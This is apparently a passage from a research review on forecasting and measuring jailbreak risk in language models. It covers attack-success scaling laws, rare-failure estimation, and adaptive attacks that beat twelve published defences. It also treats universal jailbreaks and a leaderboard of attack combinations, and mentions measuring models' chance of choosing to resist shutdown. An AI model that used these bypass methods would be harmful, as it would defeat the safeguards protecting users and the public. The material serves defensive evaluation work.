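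Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this extension on results from three open-weight models with a defence that makes the model check each request before answering. After 100 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests, while the fitted curves gave 55%, 19% and 9%. For 1,000 attempts, the curves predicted 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all lower than the rates already measured after 100. Zhang and colleagues discarded the forecasts and blamed the Beta distribution, since the attack succeeded on some requests in nearly every attempt but only rarely on many others. Their fitting method, which was cruder than that of Feng and colleagues, may also have contributed.

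They checked whether the curve reproduced the measurements it was fitted to, a simple test that any forecaster can run before trusting a curve at large N.

### Does growth become exponential?

Power laws imply that hard requests keep an attacker busy for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that a strong attack can remove this protection. They tested Llama and OLMo models with two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, which search for prompts that make a harmful answer more likely. Without an attack, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power of the number of answers sampled. Under attack, it could fall much faster, following

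1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

The power-law factor N^(−ν) matters most at first, but once N is well above 1/μ, the exponential factor takes over.

Halder and colleagues attribute the change to a minimum success probability. Weak attacks leave some requests with a probability arbitrarily close to 0. They assume that a strong attack gives every request at least a 1 − e^(−μ) chance of producing a harmful answer. If that minimum is 1%, then on average at most about 0.004% of requests will have produced no harmful answer after 1,000 attempts, whatever the distribution of probabilities above the minimum. In their comparison, a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack, while the small Llama-3.2-3B did not. This fits their view that the outcome depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training, but two models are weak evidence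 for a general rule.

Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and the crossover in *Escaping Alignment*. The paper borrows a model from physics, in which a harmful answer has to get over two barriers. One has a fixed height A for each request. The other has a height H that varies randomly with each alteration of the prompt. The probability of a harmful answer is

p = e^(−A − H/T),

where T is the temperature. Averaging over alterations gives each request a single effective barrier E and a success probability of e^(−E). Biroli finds that E roughly follows a normal distribution across requests, which means that the success probabilities are roughly log-normal.

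A log-normal distribution has far fewer probabilities very close to 0 than a Beta distribution does, so as N grows, fewer requests stay unbroken than a power law predicts, and the exponent keeps rising. In Biroli's data, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the unbroken requests still unbroken if the exponent were 0.1, but only 1% if it were 2. A rising exponent could explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts for the weaker models, and many of Feng and colleagues' forecasts, were too low.

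Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 requests from AdvBench, another public test set. Most experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights. A smaller experiment with altered letters gave the same general pattern.

The main test used results from 100 altered prompts per request to forecast results for 10,000, on two Qwen models. Biroli's curve predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta curve missed by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the method did not save any testing. The fit used 30,000 answers per request (300 to each of the 100 altered prompts), while the run it forecast used 10,000 (one to each prompt).

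Part of the advantage of Biroli's curve over the Beta curve also made little practical difference. On the smaller Qwen model, the two curves were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy differed only once the expected share of unbroken requests had fallen below one in 1,000, which is less than one request in a set of 400. The advantage matters more under a stricter judge, when up to 43 of the 400 requests never broke. Biroli's curve was still accurate to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 for the Beta curve and 1.4 to 20 for a power law.

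Biroli argues that the exponential crossover may only reflect the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once the others have broken, the unbroken share depends on that request alone, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially with more attempts. The made-up test set above shows the same pattern. Its average climbs steadily up to 10,000 attempts, but then only the last group remains, and it breaks quickly.

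To check this, Biroli drew smaller sets of requests at random from the 400. The curve for each set followed the general curve at first and then turned exponential, later for larger sets. A real floor of the kind Halder and colleagues propose would instead make the curve turn exponential at about the same N in every sufficiently large set.

This makes the test-set explanation convincing for Biroli's data, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. Biroli's model covers attacks that draw each alteration independently, and the paper excludes GCG and AutoDAN, the attacks that produced the crossover. Repeating the comparison of small and large test sets with those two attacks would be the obvious way to settle the question.

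False alarms by the judge could also produce a false crossover, because they set an artificial minimum for every request's apparent success probability. This is a real risk in Biroli's data. On one model, people found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. The smaller Qwen model's hardest request succeeded after roughly 100 attempts according to the main judge, but Biroli estimates that it would take about 20,000 under the stricter one.

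### What a defender can extrapolate

The best-supported forecasts cover a tenfold increase in attempts. Feng and colleagues predicted success over 1,000 attempts from 100, with an average error under 2 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues predicted success over 10,000 attempts from 1,000, with an error under 5 points. Both used attacks whose attempts are independent. A forecast from 100 attempts to a million would depend almost entirely on the assumed number of very hard requests, which 100 attempts can barely measure. The choice of curve also matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses a saturating exponential instead of a power law to relate success to the attacker's computing effort. This curve rises quickly and then levels off.

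Researchers can also forecast how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts at each request, Feng and colleagues estimated that three combinations of attack, model and judge would reach a 95% success rate after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Researchers disagree on how to divide a limited number of test attempts among requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Kazdan and colleagues would instead make most of the attempts at the requests that look hardest. Their formula for an ideal allocation assumes that the tester already knows each request's success probability. It gives the most attempts to requests with a probability of about 1/(2N), or 0.05% for a forecast at N = 1,000. The first approach relies on the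 Beta distribution to infer what ten attempts cannot show about the hardest requests, while the second measures those requests more directly. Kazdan and colleagues showed clear gains from their approach on simulated data but could not isolate its benefit on real data.

Forecasts are least reliable for the strongest defences, because there are so few successes to work from. When Zhang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which about 0.2% of attempts succeeded, the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell from 15 out of 100 to 8. Resampling the recorded results, a standard way to calculate error margins, gave intervals that were too low. In a simulation with a true success rate of 63% after 100 attempts, only 4% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. This happened because resampling can lose the success of a request that broke once, but can't add a success to a request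 that never broke.

Even an accurate forecast applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests that produced it. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge and requests, Feng and colleagues estimated α at 0.16 for ADV-LLM, 0.37 for random alterations and 0.99 for a third attack, Jailbreak-R1. To halve the share of unbroken requests at large N, an attacker would need about 76 times as many attempts with ADV-LLM, 6.5 times as many with random alterations and twice as many with Jailbreak-R1. Changing only the judge moved α from 0.81 to 0.54 for random alterations on Llama-3.1-8B. These models also assume that a request's success probability stays fixed, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

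Combining attacks can change the curve just as much. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 random alterations per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 after adding another known technique. On a defended Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 3% of requests with 100 random alterations each, and on 67% with 100 attempts that disguised the request as a programming task. Even a perfect forecast of the random alterations' success would have given a developer no warning of the other attack.

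## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

The forecasts in the previous section start from attacks that already succeed on some requests. But a developer about to release a model may have run thousands of tests without seeing a single failure. The true failure rate could still be high enough to matter once the model answers billions of queries. Researchers try to estimate this rate by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each test query, or by making failures more common and then adjusting the estimate to account for the change.

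### What a clean record proves

If each test has an independent chance p of failure, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n (the rule of three). Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, −log(α)/n for a confidence level of 1 − α.

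If a system passes ten thousand tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows about 300,000 failures in a billion similar queries. To be 95% confident that a billion queries would produce no more than one failure on average, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but a test with no failures cannot show this by itself. The rule covers only one kind of failure at a time. A developer who checks the same n answers for 20 kinds of failure, and wants 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, has to double each bound from about 3/n to about 6/n.

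For a task with several steps, what evaluators can conclude from a clean test record also depends on how much progress an AI agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators test the agent ten times at each step, and it never succeeds. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test results give them that confidence for up to 169 attempts at individual steps (185 with a computer-assisted calculation). If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results are enough for only 10 attempts.

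The gap is so large because the two risks grow at different rates as attempts increase. Let p be the chance of success at each step and B the number of attempts. When both p and the overall risk are small, the chance of completing the task is roughly Bp^4 if failures erase all progress and (Bp)^4/24 if they erase none. Doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. Both estimates assume that, whatever the agent has already tried, it is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test. An agent that learns from its failures could break this assumption, and this would not be visible in the test record.

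### Replaying real conversations

The rule of three applies only to queries like the ones tested. Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult, so the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more representative test. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the final answer from each and has the new model write its own. It uses the share of bad answers to forecast the failure rate after release.

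OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking before checking them against real use, and studied earlier models in the GPT-5 series retrospectively. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The models seemed unable to distinguish the simulation from real use. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of some traditional test sets. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise.

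Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. When OpenAI used WildChat to predict how often failures would occur in real use, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate.

The method relies on counting failures, however realistic the conversations are. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

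### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones and colleagues get more information from the queries that pass. A query that received a safe answer might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer next time, or a one-in-a-billion chance. They call this the query's elicitation probability. It is the same quantity as the per-attempt success probability in earlier sections. Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a much smaller test:

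1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out the tiny probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. Then fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b.
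4. For a deployment of n queries, extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

In a made-up example, the line fitted to 1,000 test queries passes through the points in the first two rows below. The other rows are forecasts.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they reach or exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
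| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A straight line in ψ means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Here the factor is 2/3, so p rises from 10^(−6) to 10^(−4), then to about 10^(−2.7) and 10^(−1.8). A developer whose worst test query had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to have a chance of about 1.7%. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law of the same form to ASR@N, but N is the number of attempts at each request, while n is the number of different queries.

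The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight far enough into the tail. The theory can't establish whether ten scores from a particular test are far enough into the tail, so experiments are needed to check the method.

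The forecast in step 4 is the worst-query risk described earlier. The line also gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, one query in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%. Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer across all n queries, by simulating a deployment. They draw ordinary queries from the test results and the most dangerous ones from the extended line.

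### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal.

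The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% when it used 900 queries to estimate the risk among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was between 3.3 and 4.0. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the method and 2.5 for the baseline.

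In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation for anyone who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word. But a model can give the same information in many different wordings, so this understates the risk. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But this was an easier problem, because a few hundred samples can measure only fairly large probabilities.

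The method also worked when no one was attacking the model. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that businesses give a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do.

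### Sampling from a less safe model

Jones and colleagues' method needs the elicitation probability of every test query, and measuring a very small one by repeated sampling is expensive. If a harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance, 500 samples will miss it 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimate from k answers is

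P(harm) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here x_i is the i-th sampled answer, p(x_i) is the probability that the original model gives it, q(x_i) is the probability that the less safe version gives it, and h(x_i) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the less safe version gives it with probability 0.2. Among 500 answers from the less safe version, about 100 will be this answer. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability.

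The estimate is right on average, but a single run can mislead if the two versions cause harm in different ways. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the less safe version is no more likely to give it. The true risk is now 0.0002. About 95% of runs with 500 samples won't include the second answer and will estimate the risk at about 0.0001. Most of the other runs will include it once, with a weight of 1, and will estimate the risk at about 0.0021, ten times too high. So the less safe version needs to stay close to the original while producing the same kinds of harm more often.

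Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. To keep it close to the original model, they either blend the two models' word probabilities or have the original model finish an answer that the less safe version began. They choose the settings with an automatic search on 10% of the requests.

Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from sampling 10,000 answers to each request from the original model, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could measure probabilities near 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often answers to harmless questions contained flattery or invented facts. The comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not directly check estimates of much smaller probabilities, such as 5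 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

The judge can also cause large errors. The original model refuses more often than the less safe version, so refusals tend to have weights above 1. If the judge wrongly labels one such refusal among 500 answers as harmful, the estimate rises by more than 0.002, or 20 times the true risk in the first example. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models don't have.

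Importance sampling can supply the probabilities that extreme-value forecasting needs. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close to the measured results. This was a fairly easy test because the set contained 25 rewordings of each original request and was split at random, so most of the unseen queries were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%.

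### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A tester without access to the weights can break one rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce an answer of at least 1,000 words, 10% of those produce at least 3,000, and 10% of those produce at least 10,000, the chance of an answer of at least 10,000 words is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The tester starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates variations on them that meet the same threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold.

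*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. The study tested ten open-weight models for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. The approach suits answer length because length increases gradually. It would be harder to apply to a model that either fully refuses or fully complies, since there would be no intermediate stages.

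The resulting probability also depends on which prompts count as random. Eshra and colleagues generate their random prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model, and using a different second model changes the probability substantially. They describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate even smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They estimated how often a random input would make a transformer produce a particular word, using models of one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the word, so its estimate was exactly zero.

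Parulekar and Liu compared two methods that avoid these zeros by working with the model's internal activations. Their own method, which works in stages, was usually more accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. An older method, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. They conclude that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side.

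### Why forecasts miss rare kinds of input

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works far better than anything else. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 queries will include about ten. If the test includes none, the line fitted to its results describes only the other queries, and the forecast will be much too low. No forecasting method can fix this if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

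In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) looked for such errors on 85,601 real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They tested Jones and colleagues' method on eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and for every model its forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 (Gemma 3 1B) to 246 (Gemma 3 27B). Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

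These tests used only 44 prompts to make each forecast, so the ten highest scores make up nearly a quarter of the test set, too large a share to count as a tail. Small test sets probably account for part of the error, but larger ones don't reliably remove it. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B on a similar set of prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest score in deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

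Random variation in the ten highest scores also makes the forecast slightly too high on average, even when the tail is a straight line. The line can also overshoot when scores approach a natural limit. Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this for answer length and toxicity ratings, where the forecasts were too high on average.

### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum try to make forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

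A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one early run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the harmful behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

They tried this in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of nearly 60 before training and less than 2 afterward. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than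 6.

In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps, and layouts with many traps were rare. The squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent simply to perform well. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

The more accurate forecasts in the password game had little practical value, because both kinds of training also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. When the chance is that small, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 60 is hardly worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 2. The result is stronger evidence that training can reshape a model's tail than that developers need such training.

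Real prompts were harder. In the first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts, training broke the models, which mostly replied with strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum then developed a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The gain is modest and the model has only 0.6 billion parameters, but this was the setting most like actual use.

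A model trained to lower a risk score may learn to do so without becoming safer. The password score considered only the first word of the answer, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

### When deployment differs from the test

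The rule of three and extreme-value forecasting both assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Users may break this assumption without meaning to, for example by finding new uses for a more capable model. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The typical forecast error rose from a factor of nearly 60 to about 5,000. Their training corrected most of this error, but only because it included examples of the stronger attacks.

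Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, so checking that the two sets of queries look alike overall is not enough. For example, if a deployment adds two extremely dangerous queries per million to an otherwise identical mix, nearly any sample a developer could realistically inspect would look the same.

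Small differences in how a request is worded can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A test that includes only one wording of each request can badly underestimate the risk, even from people who aren't trying to find a weakness.

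A developer can allow for a limited shift between test and deployment queries. If dangerous queries will be at most 100 times as common in deployment as in the test, the upper bound on the failure rate from 10,000 tests without a failure rises from 0.03% to 3%, and an extreme-value forecast should assume a deployment 100 times as large. But an attacker who has found one query that works can send that query every time, so no fixed multiplier covers this case. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to attackers who do not adapt, and note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model's answers.

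## What changes when the attacker learns from failed attempts?

Most of the forecasts described so far assume that attackers don't learn from earlier attempts. This assumption fails when a person reads a refusal, guesses what caused it and tries something different, or when a program scores each answer and builds on the best ones. Both are adaptive attacks, which use the results of earlier attempts, or knowledge of the defence, to choose the next attempt.

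### Why a low random success rate is no limit

Let p_j be the chance that attempt j succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N).

p_j stays the same when an attacker blindly repeats one request, but rises when the attacker learns from failures. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success and multiplies that chance by 1.2 after each failure. The attacker then has an even chance of succeeding within 27 attempts, while someone who repeats blindly needs 693. A short test would hardly show the difference, because after ten attempts the learner's chance of having succeeded is only 2.6%, compared with 1% for blind repetition.

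A low success rate for random attempts does not set an upper bound on the risk from an attacker who learns from failed attempts. The rate measures how often one random process produces working prompts, but the attacker can search towards kinds of prompt that this process would almost never produce.

How fast the attacker improves depends on how much each failure reveals. If a lock with a four-digit code only opens or stays shut, each failed guess rules out one of 10,000 codes. If the lock also shows which digits are correct, ten tries are always enough, because trying 0000, 1111 and so on reveals every digit. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in attacks on language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Scoring attempts only as successes or failures would have reduced their search to random guessing, so they had a second model rate every attempt from 1 to 10.

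### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or general attack programs that weren't adapted to the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks all run in a loop that proposes some prompts, scores the results, and uses the most promising prompts to write the next batch.

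| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra text that stresses the user's real task | above 95% |
| RPO | Automatically optimised protective instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against injected instructions | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injected instructions | 96% |
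| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | A second run that checks for injected actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test of whether the input diverts the model | bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The result for Circuit Breakers can also be roughly compared with blind repetition. In the best-of-N experiment, up to 10,000 random alterations per request succeeded on 52% of HarmBench requests against a model with this kind of training. The adaptive attack succeeded on every HarmBench request that Nasr and colleagues tried, although the two experiments were not designed to be compared.

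In the attack on Data Sentinel, the defence at first stopped everything the attacking program proposed, and the scores stayed uniformly low. Anyone extrapolating from these early attempts would have forecast almost no risk. Midway through training, however, the program found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. Against other defences, the scores rose more gradually.

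Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with a full description of the defence.

People did even better than the search program. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded on 69% and the humans collectively on 100%. This comparison favours the humans because it sets one program against the best result from a crowd.

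These results are strong evidence that the original tests were too weak, and Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. The results are weaker evidence about the danger in practice, because the attackers had large computing budgets and those facing filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a real service would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

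### How much adaptation adds on recent models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested fixed and adaptive attacks on three recent Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to misinformation. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

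| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search with feedback | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

In the tree search, an attacking model wrote several prompts, dropped the weak ones and developed the rest in up to three steps. A developer who tested Fable 5 only with fixed disguises would have measured a success rate more than 100 times lower than with tree search.

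Not all of this gap comes from learning. About half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 worked at the first step, before the attacking model had any refusals to learn from. Tree search also sends several prompts per request and, unlike a fixed disguise, tailors each one to the request. On Fable 5.1, a single tailored rewording did almost as well as the whole search. The comparison between the two Fable models is less certain, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

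### One search, many requests

Most of the attacks above produce a prompt for one request, so an attacker with a new request has to search again. In the best-of-N experiment, successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when reused, even on the same request. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so the attacker has to search only once. If finding it costs S and each use costs c, then m requests cost S/m + c each on average. A jailbreak that costs $300 to find adds 30 cents to each of 1,000 requests, and less if its finder shares it, because the $300 is then spread over more requests.

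This matters most for projects that need a long series of answers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which can support a harmful process over many exchanges, from one-off successes such as a toxic remark. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the forbidden information extracted by the institute's universal jailbreaks is roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide.

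Defending against universal jailbreaks also takes a lot of work, because the defender has to look for all of them while an attacker needs only one. Forkast reports that OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a common AI chip, searching automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The defender's one advantage is that fixing a shared jailbreak stops everyone who relies on it. But the fix must also cover close variants, and a broad fix can block legitimate users.

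Claude Fable 5 had this problem soon after its release on June 9, 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted the model that month because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the security company F5, Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and non-universal, that jailbreaks of this kind affect every deployed model, and that it was no reason to recall the model. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and the model returned with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests.

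Anthropic's distinction is reasonable for projects that need hundreds of answers, but it is less reassuring when one answer is enough to do serious harm. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR.AI, includes a discussion of why people may underrate targeted jailbreaks compared with universal ones.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

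FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* measures how easily an attacker can find a universal jailbreak. The researchers collected 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public sources: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions that support them, 17 ways of transforming the text or putting it in another medium, and six follow-up messages. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

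They tested the combinations on 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they discarded weak combinations early. A combination had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24, before they tried it on all 72. They called it universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of those.

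The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted how many requests got at least one harmful answer. In the results, from June and July 2026, this kind of repetition revealed little.

| Model | Requests answered in 10 plain attempts | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
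|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe when the attacker only repeats the same request, but with jailbreaks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 249 universal weaknesses and GPT-5.6 Sol had none.

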